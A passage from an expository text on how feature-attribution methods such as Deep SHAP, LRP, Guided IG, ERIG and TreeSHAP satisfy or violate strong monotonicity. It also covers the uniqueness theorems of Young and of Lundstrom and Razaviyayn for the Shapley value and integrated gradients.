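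The example also shows that Deep SHAP is not always exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single fixed baseline, contrary to a claim by Sarpong and Commey. The exact baseline Shapley scores are (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, but DeepLIFT's rule gives these scores only for network A.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output itself and divides it among each unit's inputs in proportion to their contributions. Sundararajan and colleagues report the same scores for LRP as for DeepLIFT, (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1), which are correct if the constants receive no credit. In network A, x₁ and x₂ contribute 3 and −1 to the outer ReLU, and scaling these to sum to the output of 1 gives 1.5 and −0.5.

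Another common version of LRP assigns the constants their own share of the credit. In network A, it assigns 3 to x₁, −1 to x₂ and −1 to the constant. In network B, it also assigns 3 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. These feature scores equal gradient times input, as they do for ReLU networks in general, because each unit's credit divided by its activation follows the ordinary chain rule. This version therefore satisfies strong monotonicity wherever the gradient exists, but its feature scores no longer add up to the output.

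Guided back-propagation and deconvolutional networks, two older methods for images, also depend on how the network is written. Both discard negative signals when passing back through a ReLU, so they give x₂ a score of 0 in network A at every input, although raising x₂ can lower the output. They can also exaggerate positive effects. For x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) equals 3·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x), but if each ReLU is a separate hidden unit, these methods drop the −2 in the second form and give x a score of 3 instead of 1. Replacing 3·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x) with 2·ReLU(x) makes the model twice as steep but lowers the score from 3 to 2.

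### Baselines that change with the model

Strong monotonicity compares scores that use the same baseline. A method that chooses a new baseline for each model can fail even for linear models with one feature. Suppose the input is 3 and the method uses the point where the model's output is zero as the baseline. For x − 1, the baseline is 1 and the score is 2. For 2x − 5.5, the baseline is 2.75 and the score is 0.5. The slope doubled, but the score fell because the baseline moved closer to the input. With the baseline fixed at 1, the score would have risen from 2 to 4.

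Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's output at the baseline is near zero, so that the scores can be read as dividing up the output itself. This check is harmless if the same baseline passes it for both models, as a black image might. It causes a violation only if the developer changes the baseline after a model update to keep the output there near zero.

In lending, a natural reference is an applicant who only just qualifies, but which applicant that is also depends on the model. Suppose a lender refuses applicants whose log-odds of default are above −1.3, and the only feature is the number of inquiries, n. Under the model −2 + 0.3n, applicants qualify with up to two inquiries. Under −3 + 0.5n, they qualify with up to three. For a refused applicant with four inquiries, the score relative to this reference falls from 0.6 to 0.5, although each inquiry now counts for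 more. The score still measures how far the applicant is from approval. A regulator comparing the two models should ask for both scores with the same reference applicant.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) cites methods that optimise the baseline, one of them through repeated counterfactual updates. The same problem arises if the optimised baseline depends on the model.

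### Paths that change with the model

A method with a fixed baseline can still fail the requirement if its path depends on the model. Kapishnikov and colleagues blame some of the noise in integrated gradients on steep regions that the straight-line path crosses. Their alternative, Guided IG, tries to avoid these regions. At each step, among the features that have not yet reached their input values, it moves only those with the smallest partial derivatives in magnitude. Features to which the model responds steeply therefore tend to move last.

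No feature ever moves away from its input value, so any one of these paths would satisfy strong monotonicity if the method used it for every model. The failure comes from switching paths. Take the baseline (0, 0), the input (1, 1) and features between 0 and 1, and let the model change as follows:

f₁ = x₁·x₂ + 0.5x₁,  f₂ = x₁·x₂ + 0.6x₁ + 2x₂.

The slope in x₁ rises everywhere, from x₂ + 0.5 in f₁ to x₂ + 0.6 in f₂. Guided IG moves the feature with the smaller slope first. At the baseline, f₁ has slopes of 0.5 in x₁ and 0 in x₂, so x₂ moves to 1 before x₁ moves, and x₁ gets a score of 1.5. The slopes of f₂ at the baseline are 0.6 and 2, so x₁ moves first, while x₂ is still 0, and gets only 0.6. Integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 in f₁ and 1.1 in f₂.

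Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that Guided IG has completeness and gives the same scores to networks that compute the same function. They leave open whether the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. The example shows that they are not. The difference f₂ − f₁ is 0.1x₁ + 2x₂, in which x₁ scores 0.1, so x₁ would score 1.6 in f₂ if the scores added.

Adding only 2x₂ to f₁ lowers the score of x₁ from 1.5 to 0.5, although the slope with respect to x₁ stays the same. This cannot happen with a linear method that gives ignored features a score of 0, as Lundstrom and colleagues also prove. The path methods that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn study avoid the problem by definition, because their paths depend only on the input and the baseline.

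Kapishnikov and colleagues also offer a version that keeps the path closer to the straight line by forcing the two to meet at fixed points, called anchors. They suggest 20 anchors as a reasonable default. With 20 anchors, x₁ in the example scores about 1.02 in f₁ and 1.08 in f₂, which is the right order. But if the coefficient on x₁ rises only to 0.52 instead of 0.6, the score still falls, from about 1.02 to 1.00, so anchors reduce the failure without removing it.

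Guided IG located objects in photographs better than integrated gradients did, scoring 0.712 against 0.655 on the same classifier. On retinal scans it did better only with anchors, scoring 0.863 with 20 anchors and 0.619 with none, against 0.833 for integrated gradients. These results support using Guided IG to find the relevant part of an image, but not using its scores to compare two versions of a model.

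Myana and colleagues object that avoiding steep regions also discards useful information. They describe an alternative, IDGI, which keeps a chosen path but divides each small change in output among the features in proportion to their squared slopes, so a feature's score depends on the slopes of all the others. If the model changes from x₁ + x₂ to 2x₁ + 8x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the total rises from 2 to 10. But x₁'s share falls from 1/2 to 4/68, so its score falls from 1 to 0.59 even though its slope has doubled.

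The paper's own method, ERIG, replaces these proportions with a softmax of the squared slopes divided by a constant τ. A large τ makes the weights nearly equal, while a small τ gives nearly all the weight to the steepest feature. With τ = 3, the value the paper reports as effective for several image networks, the score of x₁ in the same example falls from 1 to almost exactly 0. ERIG also never gives a feature zero weight, so in the model 2x₁ the unused feature x₂ gets a score of about 0.42.

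ERIG was designed to keep explanations stable when an image changes imperceptibly. In tests on eleven image networks, its stability was on average about 47 times that of the next-best method. But ERIG's dependence on other features' slopes is a disadvantage when two different networks are compared on the same image.

### Scores rescaled to shares

Converting scores to shares of the total can undo strong monotonicity. The change from x₁ + x₂ to 2x₁ + 8x₂ raises the integrated gradients score of x₁ from 1 to 2 but lowers its share from 1/2 to 1/5. Heatmaps often set the highest score to full brightness, and on that scale x₁ falls from 1 to 1/4.

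Shares are even less reliable when features have effects of opposite sign. Suppose the model changes from x₁ − 0.9x₂ to 2x₁ − 0.9x₂, with the same input and baseline. The score of x₁ again rises from 1 to 2, while the score of x₂ stays at −0.9. The total therefore rises from 0.1 to 1.1, and the share of x₁ falls from 10 to about 1.8.

Shares are still useful for describing one decision, such as how much of a refusal came from a short credit history. To compare models, a report can give the original scores or divide both sets by the same number. In the first example, dividing both sets by the old model's total gives x₁ values of 1/2 and 1, which keep their original order.

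### Decision trees

The best-known counterexample for tree models is *gain*, which adds up how much each feature's splits reduce the prediction error over a whole dataset. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) reports that the popular tree packages it examined used gain by default. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* shows that a feature's gain can fall when the feature becomes more important.

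In the example, two trees predict disease risk from fever and cough, with equal numbers of patients in each of the four combinations. Tree A splits on fever first and predicts 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Tree B splits on cough first and predicts 10 more than tree A for any patient with a cough. With mean squared error as the loss, cough's gain falls from 800 in tree A to 625 in tree B.

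Cough's gain falls because of the order of the splits. If tree B split on fever first, it would make the same predictions, but cough's gain would be 1,025. Counting splits has the same fault. Each tree splits once on the feature at the top and twice on the other, so the count for cough falls from two to one.

This was historically an argument for consistency, since cough adds more to the prediction in tree B whether or not the patient has a fever. It does not apply directly to strong monotonicity, which concerns scores for one prediction, because gain summarises a dataset.

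By 2018, the widely used libraries XGBoost and LightGBM included TreeSHAP, a fast way to compute SHAP values for trees. Sarpong and Commey describe two versions of TreeSHAP. Both satisfy consistency for the contributions they compute, but neither satisfies strong monotonicity in general, even in the form without derivatives.

The *interventional* version replaces absent features with values from a reference dataset, so it is random-baseline Shapley. Suppose one, two and three inquiries are equally common in that dataset. One tree adds 1 to the log-odds of default for two or more inquiries. A second tree does the same but adds another 1 at three. For an applicant with two inquiries, the score is 1/3 under the first tree and 0 under the second, because the extra jump raises the average output but not the applicant's.

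The *path-dependent* version needs no reference dataset. At a split on an unknown feature, it averages the two branches, weighting each by the number of training records that went down it. When features are correlated, these averages depend on the order of the splits. Suppose 40 percent of patients have both a fever and a cough, 40 percent have neither, and 10 percent have each symptom alone. Two trees predict 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, but one splits on fever first and the other on cough first. If we know only that a patient has a cough, the fever-first tree uses the 50 percent of all patients who have a fever, so its expected prediction is 40. The cough-first tree uses the 80 percent of coughing patients who have a fever, so its expected prediction is 64. For a patient with both symptoms, cough scores 12 in the fever-first tree and 36 in the cough-first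 tree, although the trees make identical predictions.

Sundararajan and Najmi report that Scott Lundberg, TreeSHAP's lead author, told them by email that the method assumes features follow "the distribution generated by the tree". Two trees can therefore imply different distributions for the same patients. A lender comparing tree models can avoid both failures by using the interventional version with a single, fixed reference applicant. This is baseline Shapley, which satisfies the version of the axiom that applies to jumps.

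## What the requirement singles out when joined to others

Many methods satisfy strong monotonicity, including some useless ones, but adding a few other axioms sometimes leaves only one method. Young proved the first theorem of this kind, for games in which each player is either present or absent.

### Young's theorem for games

A game gives every group S of players an amount v(S), which the group earns together. An empty group earns nothing. *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* proves that the Shapley value is the only way of dividing the full group's earnings that satisfies three axioms:

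- Completeness: the shares add up to what the full group earns.
- Symmetry: relabelling the players relabels their shares in the same way, so two interchangeable players get equal shares.
- Strong monotonicity: if a player adds at least as much to every group in one game as in another, the player's share is at least as large in the first game.

Shapley's 1953 theorem assumed completeness, symmetry and two other axioms. One was additivity, which makes a player's share in the sum of two games equal to the sum of their shares in each. The other gave a share of zero to any player who adds nothing to any group. Young assumes neither, and both follow from the three axioms above.

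Young proved the theorem by induction in the 1982 working paper, for games in which separate groups never lose by joining together. If groups can earn any amounts, a slightly simpler version of the proof works:

1. Suppose a player adds the same amounts to every group in two games. Strong monotonicity then applies in both directions, so the player gets the same share in both.
2. In the game where every group earns 0, symmetry gives all players the same share, and completeness makes it 0. A player who adds nothing to any group in another game makes the same contributions as in this one, so also gets 0.
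3. Any game can be written in exactly one way as a sum of bonuses. Each bonus belongs to a group R and is a fixed amount, positive or negative, that any group containing all of R receives. The Shapley value splits each bonus equally among the members of R.
4. Now use induction on the number of bonuses. With no bonuses, everyone gets 0. Otherwise, suppose the theorem holds for all games with fewer bonuses. If some bonus does not require player i, deleting it leaves i's contributions unchanged. By step 1, i's share is the same as in the smaller game, where it is the Shapley value. Any remaining players are required for every bonus, so they are interchangeable and split equally whatever the others leave. The Shapley value does the same, so all the shares agree.

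For example, suppose player 1 earns 10 alone, player 2 earns 20 alone, and together they earn 50. The bonuses are 10 for player 1, 20 for player 2 and 20 for the pair. The model 10x₁ + 20x₂ + 20x₁x₂, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), produces the same game. The proof builds it up from simpler games:

| Bonuses | Player 1 alone | Player 2 alone | Both | Share of player 1 | Share of player 2 |
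|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair only | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Pair and player 1 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| All three | 10 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 30 |

In the first game the players are interchangeable, so each gets 10. In the second, player 2 still adds 0 alone and 20 to player 1, so its share stays at 10, and completeness gives player 1 the other 20. In the third, player 1 still adds 10 alone and 30 to player 2, so its share stays at 20, and player 2 gets the other 30. Averaging each player's contributions over the two orders gives the same shares in the third game, (10 + 30)/2 = 20 for player 1 and (20 + 40)/2 = 30 for player 2.

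The simple version of the proof can fail if the theorem covers only certain games. Suppose three players earn nothing alone, 4 in any pair and 6 together. The bonuses are 4 for each pair and −6 for all three. Deleting the bonus for players 2 and 3 leaves a game in which the three together earn 2, less than the 4 that players 1 and 2 earn without player 3. This game is outside the class that Young's working paper covers. Young avoids the problem by starting from a symmetric game and subtracting bonuses from it.

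Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, gives a new proof of Young's theorem that works on several well-known classes of games. Pintér also notes that Shapley's axioms fail to single out the Shapley value in games where each extra player must strictly increase a group's earnings. Every player in such a game adds something, so the axiom that gives a zero share to players who add nothing never applies, and an equal split satisfies the other three axioms.

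### How much the theorem asks of a player's share

The proof uses strong monotonicity only when a player's contributions are the same in two games. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, call the axiom restricted to this case marginality. It makes a player's share depend only on that player's own contributions. They question whether this is always reasonable. For instance, if the other players become far more productive, one might want everyone's share to rise.

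A weaker form of strong monotonicity requires only that a player's share not fall when the player's contributions are at least as large as before and the full group also earns at least as much. Casajus and Huettner proved in 2014 that, with three or more players, the rules satisfying completeness, symmetry and this weaker axiom are exactly the weighted averages of the Shapley value and the equal split.

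The weaker axiom therefore permits the equal split to lower the score of x₁ in the earlier change from 3x₁ + 7x₂ to 4x₁ + 4x₂, because the total also fell. Anyone who wants a feature's score to reflect the model's response to that feature, regardless of how the model responds to the others, needs the stronger axiom.

### The dispute over symmetry

Lundberg and Lee used Young's theorem to justify SHAP, but claimed that its symmetry axiom was redundant because consistency, their name for Young's strong monotonicity, implied it. They concluded that only the Shapley value satisfies completeness, consistency and *missingness*, which requires a score of 0 for any feature missing from the input.

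Sundararajan and Najmi refute this with the function x₁·x₂·x₃. Every feature is 1 at the input and almost always 0 in the data, so the baseline is effectively zero. Their alternative method adds the features in the fixed order x₁, x₂, x₃ and credits each with the change it causes. The output stays at 0 until the method adds x₃, so the scores are (0, 0, 1), whereas the Shapley value gives each feature 1/3.

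The fixed-order method fails only symmetry. It satisfies completeness because the successive changes add up to the total change. It satisfies consistency because each score is the feature's contribution to one particular group, so if a feature's contributions to all groups are at least as large in a second model, its score is too.

Van Batenburg reaches the same conclusion with two features that each raise the output from 0 to 1 alone and together raise it to 3. Adding feature 2 first gives feature 1 a score of 2 and feature 2 a score of 1, although the features are interchangeable. The Shapley value gives each 1.5. Van Batenburg also locates the mistake in Lundberg and Lee's proof, which swaps two features and assumes that their scores swap too, a step that already requires symmetry.

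Adding symmetry back does not fully repair the theorem, because Lundberg and Lee's version also compares features that are missing from the input. Suppose feature 1 is present and feature 2 is missing. The model would output 0 with neither feature, 1 with either alone, and 2 with both. Missingness gives feature 2 a score of 0, and symmetry then gives feature 1 the same score. But completeness requires the scores to add up to the actual output, which is 1, so no method can satisfy all three axioms.

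Van Batenburg therefore restricts symmetry to features present in the input, and uses only groups of present features to check whether those features are interchangeable. A similar restriction on consistency means its condition no longer depends on what missing features would contribute. Van Batenburg proves that only the Shapley value of the present features satisfies completeness, missingness, restricted symmetry and restricted consistency.

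Lundberg and Lee's formula also needs a correction. In one example with two present features and one missing feature, the output rises from 0 to 2, but the formula gives each present feature only 1/2 because it weights the contributions as though all three were present. With the weights for two features, each gets 1, and the scores add up to 2, as completeness requires.

Even the repaired theorem assumes we have already chosen a game. Baseline Shapley and conditional Shapley define the output for a set of present features differently, and each satisfies the axioms for its own game. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore argue that the uniqueness theorem cannot justify choosing one version of the Shapley value over another.

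### Prices for continuous quantities

Costs and most model features can change gradually, so an attribution method can also use the slopes between the baseline and the input. *Aumann–Shapley prices*, named after Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, do this for a firm that makes several goods. If C(q) is the cost of producing the quantities q = (q₁, …, qₙ), the price of good i is

pᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂C/∂qᵢ(tq) dt.

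This price is the average marginal cost of the good as production of all goods rises proportionally from zero to q. Multiplying it by the quantity qᵢ gives the integrated gradients score with a baseline of zero. Cornell University adopted these prices for its internal telephone bills.

Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, show how closely they are related to marginal-cost prices, which use only the slope at q and correspond to gradient-times-input. Both kinds of price satisfy four axioms:

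- Changing the units of measurement changes the prices only by the matching conversion.
- If the cost depends only on the total quantity of several goods, as it might for red and blue cars, those goods have the same price.
- If the cost is the sum of two costs, such as labour and materials, the prices are the sums of the prices for each.
- If the cost never falls as output rises, no price is negative.

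Samet and Tauman prove that any method satisfying these axioms takes a weighted sum of the marginal costs along the line from 0 to q, with nonnegative weights. If the prices must also cover the cost exactly (completeness), the weights must be uniform, which gives Aumann–Shapley prices. If instead the fourth axiom must hold whenever the cost is non-decreasing near q, all the weight falls on q, which gives marginal-cost prices up to a constant factor.

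Baseline Shapley fails the second axiom. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with baseline (0, 0), it gives scores of 170 and 46, or 34 per unit of the first feature and 46 per unit of the second. Integrated gradients gives 36 per unit of each.

Samet and Tauman's theorem assumes that prices add when costs add. Young proved in 1985, without this assumption, that Aumann–Shapley prices are the only "symmetric" method that satisfies a monotonicity principle meant to reward managers who make their products cheaper to produce.

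### How many methods plain monotonicity leaves

Without symmetry, monotonicity allows many methods for continuous features too. The per-unit version compares a feature's score per unit of change in two models. At least for smooth models, the methods that satisfy this version along with completeness, linearity and a score of 0 for unused features are exactly those that average attributions over paths from the baseline to the input along which no feature reverses direction.

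This follows from a theorem that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn take from earlier work by Lundstrom and colleagues. The theorem uses an axiom called *non-decreasing positivity*, under which no score may be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. Per-unit monotonicity implies this axiom, as we can see by comparing the model with one that always outputs 0.

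Integrated gradients uses one such path, a straight line. Baseline Shapley averages over paths that change one feature at a time, and the fixed-order method uses only one of those paths. For x₁·x₂³ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), x₁ scores 0 if it changes first and 1 if it changes last. A weighted average over the two paths can give x₁ any score in between, so these axioms alone place almost no limit on how the two features divide the output.

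### Comparing one feature with another

*Symmetric monotonicity* removes this freedom by comparing different features, which may belong to different models. Suppose feature i and feature j both differ from their baseline values. If

∂f/∂xᵢ(x) ≤ ∂g/∂xⱼ(x) at every point x between the baseline and the input,

then

aᵢ(f) / (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ≤ aⱼ(g) / (xⱼ − x'ⱼ).

A feature that equals its baseline value must score 0. If i and j are the same feature, the requirement is the per-unit version of monotonicity. If f and g are the same model, it compares two features of that model, as in the earlier example of long and short payment delays, where Baseline Shapley violated it.

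Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies symmetric monotonicity, completeness and linearity and gives unused features a score of 0. Their first version of the theorem covers analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point.

A small example shows why the theorem works. Take the input (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) and the functions

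F = x₁·x₂³,  G = x₂⁴/4.

The derivative of F with respect to x₁ and the derivative of G with respect to x₂ are both x₂³. Since the slopes are equal everywhere, symmetric monotonicity applies in both directions. Each feature changes by 1, so the score of x₁ in F must equal the score of x₂ in G.

G does not use x₁, so x₁ scores 0 in G, and completeness gives x₂ the whole change in output, 1/4. Therefore x₁ must also score 1/4 in F, and completeness gives x₂ the remaining 3/4. These are the integrated gradients scores, whereas Baseline Shapley gives each feature 1/2.

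For other products of powers, the proof repeats this step. For example, to score x₁ in x₁²·x₂² at the same input, we need a function whose slope in x₂ is 2x₁·x₂². One such function is (2/3)·x₁·x₂³, which has one fewer power of x₁ and one more power of x₂. We already know that x₂ scores 3/4 in x₁·x₂³, so by linearity it scores (2/3)·(3/4) = 1/2 in this function. Therefore x₁ scores 1/2 in x₁²·x₂².

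Each step moves one power from an earlier feature to the last one, until only the last feature remains. Linearity then extends the result from products of powers to all polynomials.

To extend the proof to other analytic functions, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn choose a polynomial P whose slope in feature i is everywhere within 1/(2m) of the slope of f. Then P − xᵢ/m is less steep than f in that feature, and P + xᵢ/m is steeper. By monotonicity, the per-unit score of f lies between the per-unit scores of these two polynomials, which differ by 2/m. As m grows, this difference shrinks to zero, and the integrated gradients score is the only one left. This step needs the inequality in the monotonicity axiom, whereas the proof for games needs only the case of equal contributions.

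The theorem also extends to ReLU networks wherever integrated gradients is defined, but this requires either adding non-decreasing positivity as an axiom or using a form of symmetric monotonicity that compares average slopes over short steps.

### Choosing between integrated gradients and baseline Shapley

Both methods satisfy plain strong monotonicity, so it gives no reason to prefer either. But the comparison between different features excludes baseline Shapley.

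In the example, baseline Shapley averages the same slope, x₂³, in two ways. When it scores x₁ in F, x₂ is 0 in one order and 1 in the other, so the slope is also 0 in one and 1 in the other, and the average is 1/2. When it scores x₂ in G, x₂ moves from 0 to 1, and the average slope is 1/4. Integrated gradients averages the slope over the same points for every feature, so it gives 1/4 both times.

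Whether this is an advantage depends on what the values between the baseline and the input mean. If x₂ is the brightness of a pixel, values between 0 and 1 are possible inputs, and it makes sense for the score to depend on how the model responds to them. If both features are instead yes-or-no answers coded as 0 and 1, x₁·x₂ and x₁·x₂³ give the same prediction for every real applicant. But integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1/2 in the first formula and 1/4 in the second, because the score depends on how the formula behaves at impossible inputs. Baseline Shapley gives 1/2 in both, which seems more sensible here.

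Sundararajan and Najmi use a different set of axioms to single out baseline Shapley: demand monotonicity, completeness, linearity, symmetry, a zero score for unused features, and scores that do not depend on the units of measurement. No method can satisfy all of these and symmetric monotonicity, because the theorem would force it to be integrated gradients, which fails demand monotonicity.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that one attribution method is best for every purpose. They suggest using the less common axioms, such as symmetric monotonicity, to decide where integrated gradients is the better choice.

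### Why the theorem assumes more than Young's

Young did not need to assume additivity or a zero score for unused features, whereas Lundstrom and Razaviyayn assume both linearity and the zero score. The difference arises partly because features can lie below their baseline values.

In cost sharing, every quantity is positive and the baseline is zero. If the cost is always zero, symmetric monotonicity requires all goods to have the same price p. Completeness then requires p·(q₁ + … + qₙ) = 0, so p must be 0. A good that never affects the cost has the same zero slope as the goods in this case, so its price is also 0.

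This argument can fail for attributions because the features' changes from the baseline can cancel. Let the input be (1, −1) and the baseline (0, 0), and suppose the model always outputs 0. The scores (5, −5) satisfy completeness because they add up to 0, and symmetric monotonicity because both features get 5 per unit of change. For any model at this input, we can add 5 to the first integrated gradients score and subtract 5 from the second without violating either axiom. The theorem therefore needs another assumption.

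Either linearity or the zero score is enough as the extra axiom. As shown earlier, linearity and monotonicity together imply the zero score. If we assume the zero score instead of linearity, we can apply the proof's shifting step to a whole polynomial at once. For example, x₁·x₂³ + x₁·x₂ has slope x₂³ + x₂ in x₁, which is also the slope of x₂⁴/4 + x₂²/2 in x₂. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), x₁ must therefore score 3/4. With more complicated polynomials, each shift lowers the powers of the other features until only the last feature remains. Linearity then follows from the other axioms, as it does in Young's theorem for games.

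### Corrections to earlier uniqueness claims

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had already claimed in 2017 that integrated gradients was unique. They argued that only path methods satisfy a set of axioms that includes completeness and linearity, and that integrated gradients is the only path method that gives interchangeable features equal scores when they have the same baseline value and the same input value.

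Lundstrom and colleagues found counterexamples to the first step in 2022. The argument relied on results from cost sharing, where charges are never negative, whereas attributions can be negative. They repaired it by also requiring non-decreasing positivity, which leaves only methods that average attributions along paths that never reverse direction.

This axiom excludes, for example, a method that doubles each integrated gradients score and subtracts the baseline Shapley score. The method satisfies completeness and linearity, and gives unused features a score of 0. But for x₁·x₂⁹ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), it gives x₁ a score of 2·(1/10) − 1/2 = −0.3, although the output never falls as either feature rises from 0 to 1.

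Lerma and Lucas challenged the second step in 2021. The symmetry condition applies only when two features have the same baseline value and the same input value, so a method can use a straight path in those cases and a different path elsewhere. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an example in which feature i follows

x'ᵢ + (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)·t^((xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²), with t running from 0 to 1.

If two features change by the same amount, they move together as on a straight line. For x₁·x₂ with input (1, 1/2) and baseline (0, 0), the features change by different amounts, so the path is curved. The scores are 0.4 and 0.1, whereas integrated gradients gives 0.25 to each.

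The curved path also makes the scores depend on the units. If we measure x₂ in units half as large, its input value becomes 1 and the model becomes x₁·x₂/2. Both features now change by 1, so the path is straight and the scores are 0.25 each, although the model's predictions are the same.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap by requiring that scores stay the same when someone changes a feature's units or zero point, for instance from Fahrenheit to Celsius. We can then rescale any two features that differ from their baseline values so that both run from 0 to 1, where the symmetry condition applies. Under this added requirement, integrated gradients is the only method that uses a single path without reversals and satisfies the symmetry condition.

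Sundararajan and Najmi gave another uniqueness argument in 2020, based on *proportionality*. This condition requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero. Their proof also applied a cost-sharing result without ensuring that scores were non-negative where that result requires it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn again repair the proof with non-decreasing positivity.

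They consider proportionality most natural when the features are amounts of the same thing. If several people invest in one fund and the return depends only on the total, it makes sense to pay each in proportion to the amount invested. They admit that this reasoning is less natural for machine learning, where features may measure different things.
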